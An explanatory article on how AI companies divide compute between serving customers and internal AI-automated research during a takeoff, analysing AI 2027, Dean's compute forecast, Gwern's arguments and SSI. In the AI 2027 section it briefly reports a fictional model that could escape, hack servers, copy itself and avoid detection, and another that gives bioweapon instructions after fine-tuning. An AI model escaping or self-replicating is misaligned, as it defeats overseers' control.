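# Selling AI agents or keeping the compute for AI research during a takeoff

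## What the compute is used for, and what the choice is

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop AI models and run them on large stocks of specialised chips. Compute means the processing capacity of those chips and its use over time. It is expensive and limited, and a chip that is answering a customer's request cannot test a new training method at the same time. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can now do part of the work of AI research. A company can therefore use its chips to sell the agents' work to customers or to have the agents build its next model.

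AI companies use chips for two basic tasks, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions, for customers or for the company itself.

Since chips differ in speed, forecasters count them in a common unit. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, uses the H100-equivalent, which is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. Dean counts each later B200 as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit suits training better than inference. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model produces text. Dean projects a specialised inference chip for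 2027 that would match 100 H100s in processing but 200 in memory bandwidth. Moving such a chip from inference to training would give up inference capacity that the count in H100-equivalents leaves out. That loss would not occur if the chip moved from running a customer's agent to running a research agent, because both jobs are inference.

### Six uses of the same chips

Dean divides a leading company's compute among training runs, synthetic data, experiments, research automation, external deployment and monitoring.

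Final training runs produce the models that the company uses or sells. They begin with pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and continue with post-training, which improves its reasoning and its ability to act as an agent, largely by rewarding successful attempts. These runs made up less than half of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Most of the money went on finding out what to train and how, and on models that the companies never released.

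Some of the compute is used to produce synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. The company grades the output and keeps the good part. Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI had GPT-4o generate roughly sixteen tokens for every one worth keeping.

Researchers use experiment compute for test runs that show them what works. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month in which one big training run occupies most of the chips and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that do well are tested in larger runs, and the best go into the big run. The chips run one team's experiments while another team writes code, so there are few idle hours that the company could sell without slowing research.

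Research automation compute is the inference a company uses to run AI agents on its own research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It separates the engineer's tasks (writing code for an experiment, monitoring it for crashes, fixing bugs) from the scientist's (forming hypotheses, choosing among research ideas, interpreting odd results). At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. One employee of a leading company told the workshop that he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

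Research agents are of limited use without compute to run experiments. Dean expects a leading company to hold the share of compute for its research agents roughly steady through 2027, even as the agents become much more capable, and to expand the share for experiments. Additional agents would only have to wait for compute to run their tests. A company that reserves compute for research therefore needs chips for the agents and usually a larger number for the experiments they design.

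External deployment, or serving, is inference for customers outside the company. Monitoring means checking what models produce, both for customers and, increasingly, inside the company. Dean assumes that a checking model uses a tenth as much compute as the model it checks and reads about half of the traffic, which adds a twentieth to the compute used for inference. The increase is the same for customers' agents and research agents, so on this assumption monitoring gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

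Company accounts categorize compute differently. Anthropic filed an S-1, the document American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the filing counts the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's model, for paying customers as "cost of revenue". Training, research and the company's own use of Claude mostly fall under research and development. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how Anthropic decides the split. Outsiders can therefore see roughly what serving customers costs, but not how much of the rest is spent on research agents.

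### What is given up either way

The opportunity cost of using compute one way is the value of the best other use the company gives up. Suppose a company owns 100 chips. In a month, it could use them to serve customers and bring in $400,000, or to run research agents that complete 40 small projects. The company has already paid for the chips, and electricity costs about the same either way, so the opportunity cost of the research is the $400,000 in lost sales, or $10,000 per project. If the company serves customers instead, it gives up the 40 projects.

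In practice a company moves only some of its chips from customers to research. Suppose all 100 are serving customers and the company moves ten. It will turn away the customers who pay least, so it may lose $25,000 rather than a tenth of its sales, and the agents will start with the four most promising projects on the list. If it moves ten more, it will have to turn away customers who pay more, and the agents will use those chips on weaker projects. The company should stop when ten more chips would be worth as much serving customers as doing research.

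That point is hard to find because research progress, unlike sales, has no market price. Both also have effects beyond the month. A better model can bring in more sales later, and sales revenue can pay for more chips. Dean puts the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent in 2026 at about $20,000, so $400,000 would buy 20 of them if the company spent all of it on compute and could get delivery.

Anthropic says in its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "customer demand exceeds available compute". While that lasts, customers would have paid to use the chips that go to research. If the company had more chips than its customers wanted, it could use the spare ones for research without losing sales.

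Microsoft has given a rough figure for such a trade. On its January 2026 earnings call, it reported that revenue from Azure, its cloud business, had grown 39% in a year. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the figure would have been "over 40" if all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure. Microsoft had sent some of them to its own research teams and products, such as the assistant Copilot. Only part of the difference is growth given up for research, since Copilot also earns money, and "over 40" is a minimum rather than an exact figure. Still, Microsoft knowingly accepted slower growth in Azure to use chips for other purposes, including research.

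### Reserving compute and withholding a model

Reserving compute means giving chips to internal research that could have served paying customers. Withholding a model means using it inside the company without releasing it. A company can do either without the other, but people often confuse them because keeping the best model for internal researchers can look like keeping everything for research. A company can withhold its newest model and still use most of its chips to serve customers who pay for an older one. It can also release the newest model on the day it is ready and still reserve most of its chips for research, by charging a high price or limiting how much each customer may use.

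Reserving compute and withholding a model reduce revenue in different ways. Reserving compute loses sales roughly in proportion to the chips taken off the market. Withholding a model loses the extra amount customers would have paid for it over the older model. This doesn't free any chips by itself, since the older model needs chips too, but it keeps the new model's outputs away from competitors, who could study them or train on them.

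A company can also sell compute without selling a model. In May 2026, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed to rent Anthropic capacity across its Colossus and Colossus II clusters for $1.25 billion a month, according to its S-1 (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX was training Grok 5 on Colossus II at the time. The agreements run to May 2029, though either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Anthropic, a rival developer, gets no access to Grok through the rental, but it does get more compute, which it may use for its own research.

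Toner and colleagues found that companies already commonly use new models internally before releasing them. A short delay need not be a strategy, but they suggest that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer as automated research becomes more important to its competitive position. They propose that outsiders track the gap between internal and public models. Dean likewise expects companies to delay releasing their strongest models in 2027 because those models will speed up internal research so much. Faster research alone does not explain a delay, since a company can use a model for research and sell it too. Delaying helps the company only if serving customers would use chips that research needs, or if release would help rivals or do harm in some other way. Dean also mentions a middle option, in which companies might offer sensitive capabilities, such as agents for cyber defence,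 to selected corporate and institutional customers at a high price before any general release.

A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use still needs something good to sell, and it can make that by distillation. The large model produces outputs for many tasks, and the company usually filters them for quality, then trains a smaller model on what remains. The smaller model learns to imitate much of what the large one does, though it usually loses some ability. Because it has fewer parameters, each token takes less calculation and less reading from memory, so the same chips can handle more requests at a lower cost per task. Dean expects distillation to matter inside the company too. He projects that the most capable model will shrink from the equivalent of about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, through distillation and other efficiency gains, while becoming far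 more capable. A company can also distill a model from outputs it buys from a competitor's service, which is called distillation by rivals.

### Why the choice matters more in a takeoff

Ordinarily, this is the familiar business problem of dividing a budget between current sales and research. The problem changes in a takeoff, when AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland date the start of takeoff from the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do the coding work of the best human AI research engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

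They measure the effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with humans alone. If one week with AI help brings as much progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5, which is their estimate for the superhuman coder. They suppose that coding itself would be about 100 times faster, but the multiplier is much lower because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, interpret the results and decide what to try next. They acknowledge that the estimate rests largely on judgement.

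AI research done now speeds up later research, so a chip moved from customers to research early in a takeoff may be worth far more than the same chip moved a year later. If AI makes research five times as fast as humans alone, twelve weeks of work yield sixty weeks of human-only progress. If that progress produces a model that makes research ten times as fast, the next twelve weeks yield 120. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the filing as saying that this feedback loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

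Revenue can compound as well. Dean expects a leading company to extend its lead because revenue gives it access to more compute and its own agents speed up its research. The progress multiplier measures only the speedup from agents. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it for a company that is not significantly increasing its compute, so a high multiplier alone doesn't show whether the company should have sold more and bought more chips. They argue that the software feedback loop is faster than the hardware one, because a company can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

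It is also uncertain whether the research loop will keep accelerating, and participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about it. Some expected AI to take over more and more of the research until progress became explosive. Others expected capabilities to level off despite the automation, or thought that the tasks AI could not do would limit the pace of the rest. A shortage of compute was one possible bottleneck, and a company can relieve it either by moving chips from serving customers to research or by earning the money to buy more.

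A company has three main options. It can reserve its compute for research and serve few customers. It can sell as much as customers will buy and spend the revenue on more compute. Or it can keep its strongest model in-house for research and sell a cheaper one, as the fictional company OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

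## AI 2027: keep the strongest model inside and sell a cheaper one

AI 2027 is a fictional account of how AI might go from unreliable agents to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published it in 2025 as their best guess about the future. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals start out three to nine months behind it. AI 2027 describes what OpenBrain sells at each stage and usually explains why. Dean, a co-author, estimated how such a company would divide its chips.

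### What OpenBrain sells and what it withholds

Manuel reposted the first part of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum with its footnotes, which explain several of the release decisions. In late 2025, OpenBrain's best public model is Agent-0. The company has just trained Agent-1 to be especially good at helping with AI research, because it wants to automate as much of its R&D as it can and outrun its American rivals and China. It first uses Agent-1 internally, and by early 2026 the model makes its progress on algorithms 50% faster. Then several competitors release models as good as Agent-0 or better, including one that anyone can download. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, so at this stage it still sells its strongest model after a delay of only a few months.

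Late in 2026, OpenBrain's competitors seem to be catching up again. OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier for customers to fine-tune for their own uses.

In January 2027, OpenBrain changes its policy and does not release its new model, Agent-2. By then the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 triples it. The safety team also finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks and says the company in fact wants to concentrate on internal research. A footnote adds that further post-training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to launch a product yet.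 It also says that companies often take a few months between an internal result and a release, partly to let testers try to make the model misbehave.

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, even though OpenBrain has kept it off the market. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which writes code better than any human engineer. By April the company expects to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, so the safety team worries less about misuse by customers. In May neither model is on sale. OpenBrain promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deploying them, but it defined deployment as use by outsiders, so the institute sees neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3.

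In July the trailing American companies release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a model distilled from Agent-3. It is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. According to a footnote, OpenBrain designed it to run efficiently so that serving it would not slow the company's internal work.

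A week before the release, OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators. One of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons and finds that it can then give amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making them. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, and it is very hard to trick into misbehaving while it runs on the company's own servers. OpenBrain's decisions are hard to explain by safety alone, because in January it cites dangerous abilities when it holds back a model that no American rival can match, yet in July, with rivals close behind, it sells one that alarmed its evaluators. Agent-1, Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini all come out just as competitors are catching up or have released something comparable. In the scenario, then, OpenBrain times its sales largely in response to competition and chooses what to sell partly based on what its internal research needs.

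In August, the American government gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to some copies of Agent-3. By September, OpenBrain is internally using Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The story splits into two endings in October. In the one where OpenBrain races on, the company starts using Agent-5 internally in November and offers senior politicians and military leaders expensive, restricted access in December. A wider group of users in government, business and the media can choose from software and small AIs that Agent-5 has designed. The public gets Agent-5 itself in 2028, after the takeoff in the story is over and OpenBrain has presented a safety case, a structured argument that the model would refuse malicious requests.

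AI 2027 presents its forecast for 2027 as less certain than its forecast for 2025 and 2026, which largely extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. It calls the 2027 timing roughly a median guess and says progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. Every decision in the scenario to hold back a model for more than a few months falls in 2027.

### How OpenBrain divides its compute

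Dean's table gives the share of compute that a leading company would put to each use. The last column assumes the racing ending.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Research automation | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| External deployment | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
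| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Customers' share of compute falls by 20 percentage points between 2024 and the end of 2027, and the share for training runs falls by the same amount. Of those 40 points, 31 go to experiments, 5 to research agents, and the other 4 to synthetic data and monitoring. Customers therefore account for only half of the shift. Training's share falls because Dean expects no large pre-training runs in 2027. OpenBrain keeps improving the large model it trained in 2026, and it avoids spreading that model over more data centres, partly for fear of theft.

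Compute for serving customers still grows even as its share falls, because the total stock is much larger. In the fourth quarter of 2027, customers get 13% of 15 million H100-equivalents, or 1.95 million. That is 26 times the roughly 75,000 that Dean estimates OpenAI used to serve customers in 2024.

The same table implies that customers get about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, 1.7 million in the second, 2.2 million in the third and 1.95 million in the fourth. For the first three quarters, OpenBrain gives customers a smaller share of each new delivery but doesn't take away chips they already use. In the fourth, compute for customers shrinks by about 10% while the total grows by 25%. The company also limits its best model to a small group of officials that quarter.

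Dean calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast". The 2024 column has some outside support that the 2027 columns lack. He worked out the 250,000 total from reports of OpenAI's computing costs, and he checked the amount for customers against a public statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating 100 billion words a day in February 2024. Allowing for growth during the year and for the text that users send in, Dean arrived at roughly two trillion tokens a day, about what he thinks 75,000 H100s could process.

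His figures are also not always consistent. External deployment in 2024 is roughly 30% in the text, which is where the 75,000 comes from, but 33% in the table. For 2027, his summary gives about 20%, which matches the first quarter in the table but not the last. If the share were 20% in the last quarter, customers would have 3 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than in the table. The share falls in both versions, but the size of the final cut is uncertain.

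### Why the research agents stop at 6%

Dean writes that research automation in 2024 meant little more than OpenAI's staff trying new models before the public could. He estimates that 1,000 H100s would have been enough for this, giving each of about 1,000 employees some 16 minutes of generated text and reasoning a day. In his forecast, the share of compute for research agents rises to 4% in 2026 and 6% in early 2027, where it stays.

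In AI 2027, a severe shortage of compute for experiments limits how much AI workers speed up research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast as a person. Yet progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be with humans alone. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better researcher than any human and each thinking roughly 50 times as fast. Overall research also speeds up only about 50 times, roughly the speed of a single copy, because the copies lack the compute to test their ideas.

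Based on the table, OpenBrain uses one and a half times as much compute for experiments as for running agents in 2026, and almost six times as much by the end of 2027. If it moved 100 chips from customers to research in the last quarter of 2027 and kept the same proportions, about 15 would run agents and 85 would run the agents' experiments.

Although the share stays at 6%, the number of agents doubles over 2027, because the company's total compute grows and its models become smaller.

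| Research agents in 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Copies running at once | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |

OpenBrain has to choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. Dean works out both extremes for 1,000 of the specialised inference chips he expects in 2027. A 10-trillion-parameter model would take up 5 of a chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. He sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the cache, the stored record of the text each copy is working on. That is enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total. To produce one more token for every copy, the chip has to read both the model and the cache, which come to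 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

At the other extreme, the company spreads the model over groups of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group. Ten chips can together read 7,200 terabytes a second, and generating one token for every copy takes only 5.3 terabytes of reading, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second. But the 1,000 chips then run only 1,000 copies in total.

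On these figures, the slow arrangement produces nearly 20 million tokens a second in total, and the fast one produces about 1.35 million, a fifteenth as many. Dean assumes that OpenBrain values speed and the number of agents about equally and chooses an arrangement between the two. Research agents benefit from speed when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A customer who can wait until morning for a finished report doesn't need speed, so the company can use the cheap, slow arrangement. A chip moved from customers to research may therefore produce far fewer tokens than before, so counting only the chips moved understates how much output the company gives up.

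The copy counts are rough. Dean's summary has about a million copies at the end of 2027, each producing 500 words a second, but his table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The story has 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in November. All of these are far larger than any human research staff, so the argument for stopping at 6% does not depend on which is right.

### Projected revenue

Dean also projects that the leading company's revenue will overtake its compute costs in 2026, while the share of its chips used to serve customers is falling.

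| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Compute cost | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |

The $40 billion surplus in 2027 is uncertain because Dean's allocation table gives different figures for compute spending. Its four quarters of 2027 add up to $120 billion, which would cut the surplus to $20 billion. For 2026 the table has $30 billion instead of $40 billion, which would raise that year's surplus from $5 billion to $15 billion. Salaries and other costs would reduce the surplus in both years.

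The revenue line starts with OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. Dean assumes that growth slows only gradually, because businesses will pay high prices for agents that can do the work of a remote employee. He also draws on a projection by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, in which OpenBrain's revenue reaches $100 billion in mid-2027. FutureSearch looked at how long the fastest-growing companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. Four years would be a record, but successive companies have done it in less and less time.

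According to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning at an annualised rate of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. This is good evidence that customers will pay for agents, though it covers only one product.

AI 2027's forecast implies a much smaller rise in revenue per serving chip than in total revenue. OpenAI's $4 billion in 2024 works out at about $53,000 for each H100-equivalent that served customers. OpenBrain's $140 billion in 2027 comes to about $78,000, if the allocation table is right, so revenue per unit of serving compute would have to rise by less than half in three years. If better models and software let each chip do ten times as much work, the average price of a task could fall by 85% and OpenBrain would still reach its target. The harder part would be finding customers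 for about 240 times as much work as in 2024, since OpenBrain would have about 24 times as many chips serving them over the year, each doing ten times as much.

### How a cheaper model can earn more per chip

Suppose a company uses 100 chips to sell the work of its strongest model, completing a million tasks a month at $1 each, for $1 million in revenue. It then distils a weaker model that needs a tenth as much compute per task, so the same chips can complete ten million tasks a month. If customers want that many tasks done and will pay 30 cents for each, monthly revenue rises to $3 million. At that volume, the weaker model brings in more revenue at any price above 10 cents.

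Customers may not have ten million tasks. If they want only two million at 30 cents, the company earns $600,000, less than before, but it needs only 20 chips and can give the other 80 to research. Each chip serving customers now brings in $30,000 a month instead of $10,000. A company short of chips may well prefer this, particularly if its researchers are waiting to run experiments. Agent-3-mini fits the second case as well as the first, because OpenBrain designed it to leave more compute for internal work.

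The same arithmetic applies to the falling share in Dean's table. Out of every 100 chips, customers had 33 in 2024 and have 13 at the end of 2027. If a distilled model makes each of those 13 chips ten times as productive, they do the work of 130, so customers would get about four times as much work as in 2024 even if the company had bought no new chips.

Producing the small model reduces the gain, because the company has to run the large model to make training material and then train the small one, although it can spread this one-time cost over all later sales. The company also loses revenue from customers who would pay much more for the best model. A cheap model that cannot do a difficult task is no substitute for one that can, even if the customer can afford ten attempts. OpenBrain recovers some of that revenue in December, when it sells restricted access to Agent-5 at a high price.

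Selling a smaller model also saves less compute as 2027 goes on. Agent-3 takes about as much compute to run as a model with 10 trillion parameters would today. If Agent-3-mini needs a tenth as much, it is equivalent to a model with about 1 trillion. By the last quarter, Dean expects OpenBrain's most capable model to have only 2 trillion parameters, so running it would take roughly twice as much compute as running Agent-3-mini. OpenBrain could distil an even smaller model for customers, but a shortage of chips would be a weaker reason to withhold the best one. The case for withholding it would depend more on the risk of misuse and the help that a release gives to rivals.

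Companies already sold large and small models side by side in 2025. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $15 per million it produced. Claude Opus 4.1 cost five times as much. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this price gap as a sign that Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 with the help of a version of Opus given extra compute to produce better answers. That would be close to how OpenBrain makes its mini models.

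The price gap is weak evidence for this. A company can charge less for a model because it costs less to run, because it faces more competition or because it wants to win customers, however the model was trained. Anthropic was also selling Opus 4.1, so it wasn't withholding that model while it sold the cheaper one. The post suggests a closer parallel at OpenAI, which might have had an unreleased reasoning version of GPT-4.5 and used it to train GPT-5. This is also conjecture, but if it were true, OpenAI would have kept a large model inside and sold a product that learned from it, as OpenBrain does in July 2027.

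### Objections to the releases

Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the scenario for general readers, doubts that companies would launch many products during a takeoff. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), where he gives his own opinions and not the team's, he predicts that they would rather use the resources to speed up their research. The world might then have superintelligent systems in a data centre and no very good AI for consumers. The scenario is close to this, since Agent-3-mini is the only new model that OpenBrain releases to the general public in 2027. In Dean's table, customers still get between 13% and 20% of the compute that year. Both can be true because OpenBrain can keep selling older models, but the less it improves what it sells, the harder it is to believe that its revenue triples.

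Other readers questioned whether the public would get anything as good and as cheap as Agent-3-mini. One argued that the best models would cost thousands of dollars a month to run at full strength and that most people would not pay. The authors replied that the scenario already allows for this, since maximum performance is still very expensive in July 2027 while a somewhat weaker model becomes affordable. The reader accepted that capable models would be fairly cheap but expected them a little later, because of bottlenecks and random disruptions. In the scenario's 2027, models go from tripling the pace of research to multiplying it by ten or more in six months, so even a short delay could push most of the revenue past the point where OpenBrain needs it.

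Another reader raised the more serious problem that Agent-3 might outperform OpenBrain's own staff and still be unable to replace most employees elsewhere. OpenBrain trains its agents above all for AI research, and real models are often excellent at some tasks and poor at others. According to AI 2027's reply to the objection about cost, Agent-3-mini would probably be about as good as the median employee at remote work outside AI research, or somewhat worse, but still quite capable. That could be enough to sell a great deal of routine work at a low price, but it is a weaker basis for the expensive corporate subscriptions that Dean's revenue projection assumes. If the models are this uneven, a chip is worth less serving customers and more doing research, and OpenBrain has a better reason to withhold its strongest model than the scenario gives.

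A third reader thought Agent-1 sounded like a small improvement on the models of 2025 and asked why it would triple AI companies' revenue. He also pointed out that Dean had drawn his revenue trend through two figures from one company. Defenders of the forecast answered that industry revenue had been tripling each year, and that the record contained more than one figure per year, although it went back only about two years. They also argued that $100 billion is plausible for agents as capable as the scenario describes, since existing subscription businesses already earn that much. This last argument assumes those capabilities, so a reader who doubts that Agent-3-mini could do a remote worker's job has little reason to accept the revenue. Even if it could, revenue would depend on how quickly employers handed over the work. OpenBrain releases the model in July 2027, which leaves employers less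 than six months to pay for it within that year.

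## The case for reserving compute for research

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best model for research but never stops serving customers. A more radical position is that a company close to automating its own research should serve very few customers, or none, until the research is done. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this kind of argument in January 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had already founded a company on a similar plan.

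### Training the next model instead of serving customers

OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Gwern, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that a large part of its value to OpenAI lay in producing training examples for the next model rather than in serving customers. He was "mildly surprised" that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a version that uses more compute to answer each question. He thought the company might have kept it private and used the compute to train o3, the next model in the series.

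The argument begins with search, which here means letting a model make many attempts at a problem or think about it for longer. According to Gwern, a model that searches well for even a short time can match one hundreds or thousands of times larger. If o1 attempts a hard problem 1,000 times and succeeds once, the company keeps the successful attempt, cuts out the dead ends and trains the next model on what is left. That model has a better chance of solving similar problems at the first attempt, so it can solve harder ones when it searches.

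Nearly all the compute in this process goes to the 1,000 attempts rather than the training step afterwards. The attempts are inference, so they could run on the chips that serve customers.

Gwern also argues that using compute for research has more lasting benefits than selling it. A customer who pays for a long search gets one better answer, whereas a search the company runs on a training problem can improve the next model and all its later answers. Searching for longer also helps less and less, until only a smarter model can make further progress. Few customers would pay exponentially more for slightly better answers, but for the company the same spending is an investment in its next model.

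Waiting also makes a model cheaper to serve. If a new model costs 1,000 times as much to run as current ones, the company can decline to sell it, keep training, and distil the results into smaller models. In Gwern's sketch, a better model soon costs only 100 times as much to serve as today's models, then ten times as much, and eventually less. He cites DeepMind's series of Go programs as a precedent. The final network could beat any human by looking only a few moves ahead, and it played at about professional strength without looking ahead at all. Go players never saw most of the intermediate versions.

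By January 2025 there was evidence for the first part of this, since o1 did better when it produced more text and o3 improved on o1. The idea that the cycle would keep repeating was conjecture. Gwern acknowledged that this kind of training might raise test scores once and then leave progress at its usual pace, unless skills learned on one kind of problem carried over to very different ones.

He was also guessing when he wrote that Anthropic had apparently done what he recommended. He said it had trained a large model, which he called Claude 3.6 Opus, kept it private and distilled it into the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He gave no source and noted that Anthropic had not said how it trained Sonnet. Even if he was right, Anthropic was withholding a model while selling a cheaper one, as OpenBrain does in July 2027, which doesn't show that Anthropic took any chips away from customers.

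A reader who replied to Gwern asked how the company would know which of the 1,000 attempts to keep. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can check a program or a formal proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a summary of a book or a proof in ordinary English. The reader had also seen o1 reach correct answers with faulty proofs on nearly every question of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Gwern answered that the company should accept any route to the right answer at first, because so few attempts succeed, and insist on sound reasoning later. This still requires a right answer to check against, so the reserved compute would be most productive in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research is programming, but there is no such check for choosing which experiment to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that kind of judgement to hold back progress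 once coding is fast.

### A company without customers

Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever was starting Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. On its website, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and a straight shot means building it without selling weaker products along the way. The founders wanted to avoid product cycles and short-term commercial pressure, so they gave up customers for the sake of safety as well as speed.

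In November 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, could test its ideas with so much less compute than its rivals. Sutskever replied that the much larger sums raised elsewhere were partly "earmarked for inference". He added that a company with a product also needs engineers and salespeople to support it, and that its researchers spend much of their time on features for customers. He said this makes the difference in what is left for research a lot smaller.

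His point about staff adds to the case for reserving compute. Serving customers takes up researchers' time as well as chips, so a company that moved its chips to research but kept its full range of products would recover only part of the resources those products had used.

Patel objected that, on public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. At that rate, SSI's entire funding would last six or seven months. Sutskever did not dispute the figure, but said that larger companies spread their research compute over many projects and types of data, and that what matters is how a company uses it. This is a reasonable defence of SSI, but it concedes most of the earlier argument, because OpenAI could serve all its customers and still have far more compute for research than SSI.

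Sutskever also said that testing a new idea takes less compute than people think. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the boom in neural networks, on two chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, needed no more than 64 chips from 2017, which he estimates equal about two modern ones. If important ideas take so little compute to test, a company with millions of chips would gain little by diverting more of them from its customers. But he accepted that more compute helps in building the best possible system, especially when every company is using the same methods.

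SSI is less committed to the straight shot than it was. When Patel asked whether it was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He liked being free of day-to-day competition, but gave two reasons why SSI might change course. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it. He said that reading an essay about a future AI is no substitute for watching one work. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, which he said might affect SSI's plans. He thought even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

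He also expected a superintelligence to keep learning after its release, and compared it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little and has to learn each job by doing it. If such systems develop this way, serving customers is part of the research, and a company that starts too late will miss some of what it needs to learn.

Investors have paid for SSI's compute so far. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply its new Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the investment at about $5 billion, which SSI is expected to spend on NVIDIA processors. A chip maker has an unusual reason to finance such a company, since much of the money comes back as sales.

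Globes also reported in late August 2026 that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said SSI intended to launch its first language model within days. His account is weaker evidence than a release would be, but if SSI does start selling a language model before it has a superintelligence, it will have abandoned its original plan about two years after announcing it.

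### What a delay is worth when progress accelerates

A company that uses a model internally for three months before selling it has a three-month lead over its customers. This lead gives it little advantage when models improve slowly, because the older model on sale is nearly as good, but the gap between the two models becomes much larger if progress keeps speeding up.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. Uplift here is roughly the progress multiplier for software research.

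| Date in the forecast | Uplift inside the company | Uplift with a model three months old | Uplift with a model six months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 (automated coder) | 2.8x | 2x? | 1.5x? |
| February 2029 (AI that outperforms top human experts) | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 (superintelligence) | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

In a forecasting model's outputs, insiders work 1.4 times as fast in June 2028 as people whose AI model is three months old, about nine times as fast by February 2029, and about 20 times as fast by May. Nobody has observed an uplift anywhere near 84.

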